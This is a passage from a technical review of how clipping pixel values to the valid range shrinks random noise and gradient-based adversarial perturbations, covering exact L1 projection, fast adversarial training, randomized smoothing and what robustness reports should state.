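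A second design used 3×3 kernels in one layer, so that neighbouring pixels could share a pattern, as they do in images of snow or rain. This gave the generator more ways to fool the classifier, so Rusak and colleagues reduced the noise size to 70. For MNIST, they used the 1×1 design with a size of 10, which is close to the 9.5 that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 typically reaches after clipping on an image of pure black and white pixels.

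### The cost of filling the budget

Raising the scale restores the size of the noise by pushing the unsaturated values further, which saturates more of them. In the four-value example, two values are saturated at the naive scale and three at the exact one. The angle between the final perturbation and the original noise direction also grows slightly, from 37 to 39 degrees.

The effect is larger for strong noise on photographs. If pixel values are evenly spread and the L2 budget is 135, Gaussian noise at the naive scale has σ ≈ 0.35 and saturates about 28% of the values. Reaching the full budget requires σ ≈ 0.5, which saturates about 39%. The noise that reaches the model is then further from Gaussian, with more pixels at black or white.

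The correction also changes the noise level from image to image. For a small L2 budget, a black image needs a scale about 41% larger than a mid-grey one, so the same ε corresponds to different values of σ. This suits an attack that allows every image the same total change. A test that simulates a sensor should keep σ fixed, even though clipping then removes some of the noise, because real sensors don't amplify their noise to compensate for dark scenes.

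## The same loss in gradient-based attacks

Attacks that follow the model's gradient can also lose part of their budget to clipping. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed this for attacks with an L1 budget. It also compared the same attacks with and without a correction, a comparison that Rauber and Bethge did not publish for noise.

### Projecting onto two limits

After each gradient step, projected gradient descent (PGD) projects the image, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed one. An allowed image is within both the budget and the valid range.

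Two earlier L1 attacks, SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) and one by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), projected onto the L1 budget and then clipped to the valid range. The result is always allowed, but it may not be the allowed image nearest to the unprojected one. Croce and Hein proved that its L1 distance from the original image is never larger than that of the exact projection, and is often smaller.

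To project onto an L1 budget alone, an attack subtracts the same amount, λ, from the size of every change, stopping at zero. It chooses λ so that the remaining changes add up to ε. The exact projection also subtracts a common amount, but it limits each change to the value's room:

size of change i = max(0, min(|proposed changeᵢ| − λ, roomᵢ)).

This example uses the same four-value input, with an L1 budget of 0.8 and a gradient step that would make the changes in the second column. The rooms are still 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

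| Start | Proposed change | Budget only (λ = 0.3) | Budget, then clipping | Exact projection (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| L1 size | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The older method allocates 0.5 of the budget to a value that can change by only 0.1, so clipping removes the other 0.4. The exact projection allocates that 0.4 to the last two values instead.

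The proof follows the same reasoning. The exact projection counts only the movement each value has room for, so the λ it subtracts to bring the total down to ε is never larger than the older method's, and every value moves at least as far. The total movement is strictly larger whenever clipping removes some of it in the older method and the exact projection fills the budget.

Both methods can return any allowed image, because they leave an image unchanged if it already satisfies both limits, so Croce and Hein's statement that the older method "hides" part of the allowed set is not strictly true. But a step taken near the edge of the budget usually overshoots, and the older method then returns an image further inside the budget. In a simulation on random images, with steps as long as the whole budget, this gap was widest when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, and SLIDE changes 31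 at a time on CIFAR-10.

The exact projection takes little extra time. The total change is piecewise linear in λ, so Croce and Hein sort its breakpoints, much as in the exact rescaling of noise. Each value has two breakpoints here, because as λ rises the value first moves off its limit and later returns to its original level. On 1,000 images with 100 iterations, their full attack took 27 seconds and SLIDE took 25.

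Projection and rescaling have different purposes, though, and give different results. Rescaling the proposed changes in the table to an L1 size of 0.8 would move the last two values by 0.467 and 0.233, which keeps their original ratio of two to one. Projection moves them by 0.5 and 0.2, which is slightly closer to the proposed image. Projection also leaves a step unchanged if it falls short of the budget, whereas rescaling enlarges it. Leaving the step unchanged suits PGD, which can use the rest of the budget in later steps, but a noise attack has only one step per draw and can't use what is left over.

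### What the older projection cost

Croce and Hein tested SLIDE, the attack by Maini and colleagues, and two versions of their own attack, L1-APGD, each with both projections. They used an L1 budget of 12, 100 iterations and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One target model had been trained to resist L1 perturbations and the other L2 perturbations.

In almost every case, attacks using the exact projection lowered robust accuracy further. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks, large for L1-APGD, and clearest on the L2-trained model. Croce and Hein plot these results as curves and give no accuracy figures for the projection alone.

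The older attacks may have gained so little because their steps were short. Every iteration starts from a valid image, so clipping can remove no more than the latest step added. When a step takes the image over the budget, the older projection leaves at most one step's length of the budget unused. SLIDE's steps had an L1 length of 3.06, about a quarter of the budget. L1-APGD begins with steps of 12, the whole budget, and can later shorten them to 1.2. Repeated small steps automatically correct part of the loss, which a single draw of noise cannot do.

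The published accuracies compare whole attacks. Besides using the exact projection, L1-APGD adjusts its step length and the number of values it changes, and it searches within budgets of 36 and 24 before narrowing to 12. With 100 iterations each, L1-APGD lowered robust accuracy further than SLIDE on 11 of 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points (median 5.3). For the two models in the projection test, robust accuracy was 61.3% and 27.1% under L1-APGD, compared with 66.6% and 32.3% under SLIDE. The projection accounts for only part of these differences.

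On the twelfth model, L1-APGD did worse than SLIDE, leaving robust accuracy at 41.4% compared with SLIDE's 33.3%. That model masks its gradients, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced its robust accuracy to 20.2%.

Square Attack also needed a correction for clipping. It searches at random for a harmful perturbation, and its original version places each candidate at the edge of the budget and then clips it. Croce and Hein found that this worked poorly in L1. Their version triples the candidate perturbation, then projects it exactly onto the set of inputs that satisfy both the budget and the valid input range, so values that still have room to change can use the budget. On all 12 models, it left lower robust accuracy than the two other attacks that work without gradient access.

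The choice of attack also affected adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbations made to fool it. A model trained with SLIDE continued to resist SLIDE, but its accuracy under L1-APGD suddenly fell to almost zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Training with L1-APGD avoided this and gave a model 59.7% robust accuracy under the worst case of several attacks, 7.9 points above the next best model. Croce and Hein have no firm explanation for the failure, but they suspect it happens because SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of values. The result therefore isn't good evidence about clipping.

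### Why L1 suffers most

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, the L2 budget allows a change of about 0.009 per value, and the L∞ budget allows 0.031. Most values in a photograph can change by that much without being clipped. An L1 attack concentrates its budget on a few values, which don't have enough room for the larger changes.

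The extreme case is a single step chosen to raise the error as fast as possible. If values had no valid range, the best L1 step would put the whole budget into the one value with the largest gradient. With a budget of 12, that value would have to move by 12, but it can move by at most 1, so clipping would remove at least 11/12 of the step (about 92%).

Croce and Hein derived the best step that respects both the budget and the valid range. It moves the value with the largest gradient all the way to its limit, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. For images with evenly spread values, a budget of 12 allows about 25 such moves on average. This result partly justifies the older attacks' practice of changing many values at once, which their designers adopted to save iterations.

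In L∞, clipping to the budget and then to the valid range gives the nearest allowed image, and reversing the order gives the same result. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) combines both limits into one interval for each value, from max(x − ε, 0) to min(x + ε, 1).

They also object that the gradient doesn't account for the clipping that follows, so it can keep pushing the image toward a limit that the image cannot cross. Their attack lets the image exceed the limits at first and adds a penalty that gradually brings it back. It found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples on average than a clipping attack that measured the model's error in the same way. An attack that uses an exact projection can therefore still be improved slightly.

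L2 attacks have the same problem as L1 attacks, though it is usually milder. Projection onto an L2 budget multiplies every change by the same factor, and clipping then makes the total change smaller than the budget allows, as it does with naively scaled noise.

### Choosing a scale with clipping in mind

Raising the scale to make up for clipping also distorts the perturbation's direction. This matters little for random noise, but a gradient attack relies on its direction to increase the model's error, so a smaller scale that causes less clipping may work better.

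*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) studied this trade-off in L∞ attacks. Most of these attacks keep only the sign of the gradient, so every input value moves by the same amount. The paper's methods keep the relative sizes of the gradient's components, which follows the gradient's direction more closely but pushes some values past the budget. Clipping here mainly enforces the budget rather than the valid range.

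One version gives each step the same L2 size as the usual sign-based step. The other sets the scale so that the gradient's Kth smallest component moves by one standard step. A higher K means a smaller scale, less clipping and a more accurate direction.

The scale adapts to each gradient, but K is fixed. After trying values of K at intervals of 500, the researchers chose 120,000 for attacks on ordinary models and 200,000 for attacks on adversarially trained ones. Their images have 268,203 values, so about 55% of them move further than the standard step in the first case and 25% in the second. The method doesn't measure how much clipping removes from a particular image.

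To test it, they made perturbations for 1,000 images using one model and tried them on others. The version with K raised the success rate of a basic iterative attack on ordinary models by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from keeping the gradient's proportions. The effect of clipping is easier to see in an attack that accumulates gradients over several steps. The version without K clipped most pixels and did not noticeably improve that attack, while the version with K improved it by 3.3 points.

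### Clipping to the budget after a random start

Clipping also shrinks perturbations in fast adversarial training, but there it enforces the perturbation limit ε. Adversarial training with PGD is slow, so faster methods take a single gradient step. A common version starts with uniform noise between −ε and ε, moves each value by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the total change to between −ε and ε.

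With ε = 8/255, this clipping reduces the root-mean-square change per value from about 11/255 to 7.1/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) derived the formula for the reduced size in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, ignoring the valid range to simplify the calculation.

They argued that the random start helps because it makes the resulting perturbation smaller. Large single steps are more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting, because the model's error is less close to linear over longer distances. When they dropped the noise and shortened the step to 7/255, robust accuracy was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with noise and clipping. The full step of 8/255 without noise gave 36.4%.

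de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got good results by removing this clipping altogether. They found that it cancelled part of the gradient step and left the perturbation closer to plain noise. Their method starts with noise of up to 2ε and keeps the whole gradient step, and it avoided catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that this method still clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1. They note that its perturbations are larger, so smaller perturbations cannot explain its success. They credit the greater variety of perturbations instead.

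Clipping to the budget shrinks the perturbation by an amount that depends on the noise, the step and ε, so the expected reduction is the same for a black image as for a grey one. Researchers can remove this clipping during training because training perturbations don't have to stay within the test budget. An attack still has to produce a valid image, so the success of training without budget clipping doesn't justify leaving pixel values unclipped.

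### Current L1 attacks

Recent L1 research has adopted the exact projection. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) projects onto the budget and the valid range jointly instead of alternating between them, and calls this standard. It also caps how far any single value can move, to test whether L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few pixels. With a cap of 1, this is the ordinary joint projection.

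Attacks in other norms still commonly clip afterwards. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) contrasts L1-APGD with the original APGD, which doesn't account for the valid range during its search and clips at the end. The paper also describes an attack that accounts for the range in any Lp norm with p of at least 1.

Another option is to avoid projection. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) covers attacks that find the point in the allowed set that best matches the current gradient, then move part of the way toward it. Simple formulas give that point for L1, L2 and L∞ budgets, but they don't account for the valid range, and the L1 formula puts the whole budget into one value. Croce and Hein's formula for the best step gives the equivalent point for an L1 budget and the valid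 range together. Any blend of two allowed images is also allowed, so an attack that used this formula would never need to clip.

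## What the loss does to robustness measurements

A noise attack that ignores clipping makes a model look more robust than it is. If accuracy falls as noise grows, the accuracy recorded for a budget of ε is too high, because it was measured with noise that clipping had made smaller than ε.

### Plotting accuracy against effective size

Suppose clipping removes a quarter of the noise, roughly what it does on MNIST digits, and a tester measures accuracy at nominal L2 sizes of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The accuracies in this illustration are invented. N marks each result at its nominal size, E marks the same result at its effective size, and the asterisk marks the accuracy without noise.

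```
accuracy
100% | *
 90% |       E N
 80% |
 70% |             E   N
 60% |
 50% |
 40% |                   E     N
 30% |
 20% |                         E       N
     +-----------------------------------
       0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
              L2 size of the noise
```

Both curves come from the same runs of the model, so the tester can draw the corrected curve by computing the effective sizes, without running the model again. At a size of 6, the N curve shows an accuracy of 40%, but that noise measures only 4.5 after clipping. Noise that measures 6 after clipping lowers accuracy to 20%. The corrected curve ends at 6, so this test provides no evidence about noise that measures 8 after clipping, although the tester requested noise of that size.

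Measuring the effective size corrects the noise-size axis, but the size still varies from image to image. At a nominal size of 6, a black image receives about 4.2 and a mid-grey one receives 6, and an average over images hides the difference. The tester can record each draw's effective size and group draws of similar size, or use exact rescaling to give every image the same amount of noise. Rauber and Bethge mention that vision science also needs this control, because researchers there add perturbations of a set size to images and measure how well people recognise the content.

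Minimum-size tests avoid the bias if they record the perturbation's size after clipping. The attacks that Scionis and colleagues use must return a valid image, so their curves of accuracy against perturbation size already use the size after clipping.

### Which comparisons go wrong

Clipping distorts a comparison between two models least when they are tested on the same images with the same noise draws. Both then receive identical clipped noise, so the model with the higher accuracy did handle that noise better on those images. But the published budget still overstates the noise. A ranking labelled ε = 6 may describe an effective size of 4.5, and if the two accuracy curves cross between those sizes, the ranking at an effective size of 6 is reversed.

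Comparisons between groups of images are less reliable. Suppose a model fails on both black and mid-grey images once the noise has an effective L2 size of 8. At a nominal size of 10, the noise on the mid-grey image keeps its full size and the model fails, but clipping reduces the noise on the black image to about 7.1 and the model passes. A tester comparing night photographs with hazy daytime ones could wrongly conclude that the model handles noise better at night.

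The loss varies even more between datasets. Small noise loses 23% to 29% of its L2 size on MNIST digits, but much less on photographs, which have far fewer pixel values at exactly 0 or 1. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), a study of how image encoders respond to small changes, found that such values make up 0.03% of the median image in a set of 1,000 from ImageNet, and less than 0.5% of the image in three quarters of the set. On the median image, noise too small to push any other value past 0 or 1 would lose less than 0.01% of its L2 size.

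The gap between datasets narrows as the noise grows. At σ = 0.38, clipping removes about 23% of the noise on a photograph with evenly spread pixel values, which is similar to the loss on MNIST. A tester therefore can't correct a comparison between digits and photographs with a fixed factor for each dataset.

Different kinds of noise can also lose different amounts. Gaussian noise has longer tails than uniform noise, so more of its size lies in draws that overshoot. At σ = 0.2 on evenly spread values, clipping removes about 11% of the L2 size of Gaussian noise and 9% for uniform noise. The difference is larger for noise that never needs clipping. *ConwayNet* lists the strengths it uses for three types. At the fifth level, the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.38. The shot noise, which imitates random variation in the number of photons a sensor counts, corresponds to an average of 3 counts for a white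 pixel. The impulse noise replaces 27% of values with black or white. For an image with evenly spread values, their sizes are:

| Noise | Typical change per value before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Shot | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Impulse | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Typical change here means the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 size divided by √n. Before clipping, the impulse noise appears to be the smallest by more than a fifth. After clipping, all three noises are nearly the same size. If a model did worst on impulse noise, a reader who saw only the sizes before clipping might conclude that it was unusually sensitive to a small disturbance, when it had received about as much noise as in the other tests.

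### How much noise it takes to fool one network

Rusak and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running a minimum-size test that counted only valid images. For each image, they drew a noise vector and searched outward along its direction until the network made a mistake.

To mislead the standard ResNet50, Gaussian noise needed a median size of 39.0 and uniform noise 39.1. Noise from a small generator network trained to mislead the classifier needed only 16.2, which is 58% less than Gaussian noise. If pixel values were evenly spread, the nominal sizes would have been about 41.4 for Gaussian noise and 41.0 for uniform noise. Using them would have reversed the order of two nearly equal results, but it would not have obscured the much larger effect of changing the noise distribution, because it would have inflated the Gaussian figure by only about 6%.

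Training on noise raised the sizes considerably. For the comparison below, Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators against each network and averaged the results, so the standard network's figure for learned noise differs slightly from 16.2. The last column comes from a separate test with a gradient attack.

| Training | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed | Accuracy under the L2 gradient attack |
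|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 15.7 | 41.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 | 49.0% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 50.1% |

The figures for uniform noise are within 0.3 of those for Gaussian noise in every row. Training on learned noise made the network 3.5 times as tolerant of Gaussian noise by the measured sizes. The improvement would appear to be nearly five times by the nominal sizes (about 41 and 200 on evenly spread images), because clipping matters more in the bottom row than in the top one. Using nominal sizes in a minimum-size test of this kind therefore exaggerates the benefit of a defence as well as the robustness of each model.

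The gradient attack shows how far noise is from the worst case. In L2, Rusak and colleagues used DDN, which lengthens or shortens its perturbation after each step. They give the maximum perturbation size as 0.12 in the main text and 0.125 in the appendix. The attack reduced the standard network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%, so with perturbations of at most 0.125, the network misclassified more than half of all test images, including those it already misclassified without a perturbation.

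The paper doesn't state the units of the gradient attacks' limit of 0.125, which affects how it compares with 39.0. The noise sizes refer to pixels from 0 to 1, but preprocessing shifts these values and divides them by about 0.225 before they reach the network. If the limit refers to pixels, Gaussian noise has to be at least 300 times as large as the gradient perturbation. If it refers to preprocessed values, the limit is about 0.028 in pixel units and the factor is about 1,400. The √d argument predicts a factor of about 388 for an image of this size. The 6% error from clipping makes little difference to either ratio.

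Noise tests can also rank models differently from gradient attacks. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that other researchers had trained on gradient perturbations. Under the L2 attack it kept 58.1% accuracy, well above all three networks in the table, although its accuracy on clean images was only 60.5%. On the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, it averaged 20.5%, below the standard network's 29.3%. Its lower clean accuracy explains part of the gap, but correcting the size of the noise would not make the two tests rank the models the same way.

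### From a noise error to the nearest error

Noise results can still help to estimate how close the worst case is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear model, whose boundary is flat. Gaussian noise moves the input toward this boundary by an amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. If a share μ of draws crosses the boundary, its distance is

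d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away.

A typical noise vector at σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 0.1√n, where n is the number of input values. In three dimensions that is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the decision boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is 5.54, so a 1% error rate under this noise implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

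Real networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies and compared it with the distance to the nearest error found by PGD. Most results were close to the linear prediction. In one example, an ImageNet model classified a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws of noise with σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024.

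Ford and colleagues never mention clipping in this analysis, and their figure of 5.54 is σ√n, the size of unclipped noise. The formula also assumes that the noise stays Gaussian. Clipping would have reduced the noise's size to about 5.24 on a CIFAR-10 image with evenly spread pixel values, and treating the clipped noise as slightly weaker Gaussian noise would put the error at 0.22 instead of 0.23.

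That small change does not include the average shift. On average, clipping brightens nearly black pixels and darkens nearly white ones, and at σ = 0.1 this fixed pattern has an L2 norm of about 0.58 on the same image, more than twice the distance to the boundary. A pattern unrelated to the boundary would typically move the input only about 0.01 toward or away from it, but the formula could be much further off for a model that is sensitive to reduced contrast.

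Other steps in preparing images can affect measured accuracy more than clipping does. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained with Gaussian noise on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as compressed JPEGs. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. A report that corrects the noise for clipping therefore also needs to state the file format.

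### More draws compared with larger draws

Testers can strengthen a noise attack more by repeating it than by correcting its size. If one draw fools the model on a given image with probability p, N independent draws include at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

At p = 1%, 100 draws (the default in Foolbox's repeated attacks) succeed 63% of the time.

To compare this with the gain from filling the budget, suppose the boundary is flat and clipping changes only the noise's size. The table shows how an error rate of 1% changes when the lost size is restored, for a photograph with evenly spread values at σ = 0.1, where clipping removed about 5% of the noise's size, and for a typical MNIST digit, where it removed 23%.

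| Noise | One draw | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1% | 63% |
| Corrected, photograph | 1.4% | 75% |
| Corrected, MNIST digit | 3.6% | 98% |

For a single draw, the correction helps less than one extra attempt would on the photograph, and less than three would on the digit. With a flat boundary, at least half of all random directions point away from the error, so one draw can't succeed more than 50% of the time at any scale, though several draws together can. The correction and extra draws work well together because the correction raises the chance of success on every draw.

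The formula applies to one image at a time. A model with an average error rate of 1% over a test set could always fail on 1% of the images and never on the rest, and repeated draws would then reveal no new errors. Ford and colleagues found that errors were spread more widely. For a CIFAR-10 model trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, 100 draws have a 9.5% chance of including an error, and the 10,000 draws that Carlini and colleagues recommend for special cases almost always include one.

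Robust accuracy therefore depends on the number of draws as well as their size. A model tested with one draw at ε isn't fairly comparable to a model tested with 100. The number of draws could easily affect robust accuracy more than clipping does.

Even with more draws, random noise is still not a worst-case test. At the usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5, Gaussian noise has a σ of about 0.009. The best of 10,000 draws typically moves an image about 0.035 toward a flat boundary, and the best of a million moves it about 0.044. A perturbation aimed directly at the boundary moves it 0.5. On an image with evenly spread pixel values, clipping removes only about 0.5% of the noise at this budget, so correcting for it would change these distances by less than 0.001. The correction matters when testers compare noise results with each other, but it can't show that a model would withstand an attacker who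 chooses the direction.

### Tests that define noise by σ

In some tests, it is fine for clipping to shrink the noise. ImageNet-C, for example, defines each level of Gaussian noise by σ and includes clipping in the procedure. Rescaling the noise to a fixed L2 size would make it a different test, and the results could not be compared with published ones.

When noise is very strong, σ can also be a more informative label than the effective size. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It adds Gaussian noise with σ from 0.1 to 3.0 to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, then clips the result. Near the top of that range, raising σ barely increases the effective size. The table gives the typical change to a mid-grey value and, for two mid-grey values that differ slightly, the average share of their difference that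 remains after clipping.

| σ | Typical change after clipping | Original contrast that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 13% |

Between σ = 1 and σ = 3, the effective size of the perturbation rises by only 11%, but the remaining contrast falls by about two thirds. A plot against effective size would place these two tests at almost the same point on the axis, although the image is much harder to make out at σ = 3. A plot against σ would separate them, but a reader might wrongly think that the perturbation had tripled in size. A report on such strong noise should give both σ and the effective size.

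Randomized smoothing also depends on σ. This method provides a guarantee against L2 perturbations instead of an attack result. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the guaranteed radius as

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability of the most common answer. No perturbation with an L2 size below R can change that answer. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. In practice, a tester estimates a lower bound on p from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

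The proof relies on the distribution of the noise and doesn't require the noise to fill a budget. Clipping doesn't invalidate the proof, as *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains for sound recordings clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The noise is still Gaussian when the method adds it, and clipping acts as the first step of the classifier. The guarantee then covers clipping and the classifier together, and does not cover the classifier's behaviour on unclipped noise.

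Exact rescaling can't count as part of the classifier, because the scale depends on the original input and the noise draw separately, while a classifier receives only their sum. It would also give neighbouring inputs different noise levels, but the proof by Sun and colleagues requires σ to stay constant throughout the region that the guarantee covers. They do allow σ to vary between inputs, because the value that gives the largest radius depends on the image.

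The audio paper still measures how much clipping changes the noise. For each draw, it computes the difference in L2 size between the original noise and the remaining perturbation, as a fraction of the original size, and then averages over the draws. For clipping, this is the average fraction of the L2 size lost. The paper treats this figure as a check on the implementation, separate from the guarantee.

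### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers, mostly on gradient attacks, measure perturbations after clipping. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) give the clearest example in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked small networks on MNIST with single gradient steps, clipped the images, and averaged the perturbation sizes over 1,000 images. An L2 budget of 0.125 gave an average size of 0.097 after clipping, a budget of 0.5 gave 0.381, and a budget of 2 gave 1.505.

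The loss was 23% to 25% at every budget, within the range calculated for small random noise on MNIST digits. The agreement is plausible because about half of the gradient steps on black pixels should also be toward darker values, but these measurements don't test random noise directly.

The same paper shows that whether two attacks count as equally large depends on the norm. One attack moves every pixel by ε. Another scales the gradient so that only its largest component reaches ε. At ε = 8/255, both have an L∞ size of about 0.03 after clipping, but their L2 sizes are 0.666 and 0.163. An undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under the first and 5.5 under the second. Ismalej and colleagues suggest that future work could match attacks by the size actually applied. Here, that would change the comparison greatly if the sizes were matched in L2, but very little in L∞, where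 they are already close.

Other papers use measured sizes to rule out an unfair advantage. Shirian and Vadaei report how much of the budget their attack uses. They find that the average L1 size of its perturbations is no larger than for the attacks they compare it with, so its success doesn't come from a larger total change. They also report that its largest single change is consistently bigger. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* compares capped and uncapped perturbations with roughly equal measured L1 sizes, which separates the effect of concentrating a perturbation from the effect of enlarging it.

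Saving an image after clipping can change the perturbation again, because pixel values are rounded to 256 levels per colour channel. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures L∞ perturbation sizes on the saved images, after this rounding. Of 120,000 attacked images, 7,370 (6.1%) were identical to the originals. The search had found no usable perturbation for 328 of them, and rounding had erased the perturbation in the other 7,042. The paper's table of sizes covers only the images that changed, so readers also need the 6.1% figure to know how often the attack left an image unchanged.

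Rounding can also enlarge noise. Gaussian noise with an L2 size of 0.5 on a 224×224 colour photograph has a standard deviation of about a third of one pixel level. Rounding leaves about 87% of the values unchanged and moves nearly all the others by a full level. This makes the L2 size about 9% larger, so it has to be measured on the final image to be accurate.

Some papers report only the nominal budget. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, attack models that predict brain activity from images. They use an L2 budget of 5 and clip at the end, but don't report the perturbation's size after clipping. As a control, they shuffle the perturbation into random noise of the same size, which hardly affects the models. The omission is probably harmless here, because noise of this size has a standard deviation of 0.013 when spread over a 224×224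 colour image, and clipping would remove about 0.7% of it if pixel values were evenly distributed. The same omission would be serious on MNIST or in a test with much stronger noise.

Recent noise benchmarks mostly state σ or a numbered severity level. *ConwayNet* gives the full formula for each type of noise, including the clipping and the rounding that follows it. *SwordBench* (2026) takes its noise from ImageNet-C and uses the fourth of its five levels, since the fifth often hides the object. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, values chosen in preliminary experiments to make the images look about as degraded as those with other kinds of corruption. Matching kinds of noise by appearance is reasonable, but it doesn't give them equal norms.

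### What a noise test should report

A tester can estimate in advance whether clipping will matter: small noise loses a fraction of about σ/2 of its L2 size on evenly spread values, and at least another f/4 or so if a share f of the values is at a limit. Whatever the estimate, a reader can interpret or repeat the test only if the report states:

- the valid range, and whether ε or σ refers to raw pixels or preprocessed values;
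- the noise distribution, the attack's exact name and the library version;
- whether the software clips the noise, and whether the stated size applies before or after clipping;
- the effective size in the norm of the budget, measured on the images the model received, with its median and spread, and separately for any groups or datasets under comparison;
- any rounding or compression after the noise;
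- the number of independent draws per image, and whether one successful draw counts as a failure of the model or the results are averages over draws;
- for a corrected attack, how many draws could not reach the budget and what the tester did with them.
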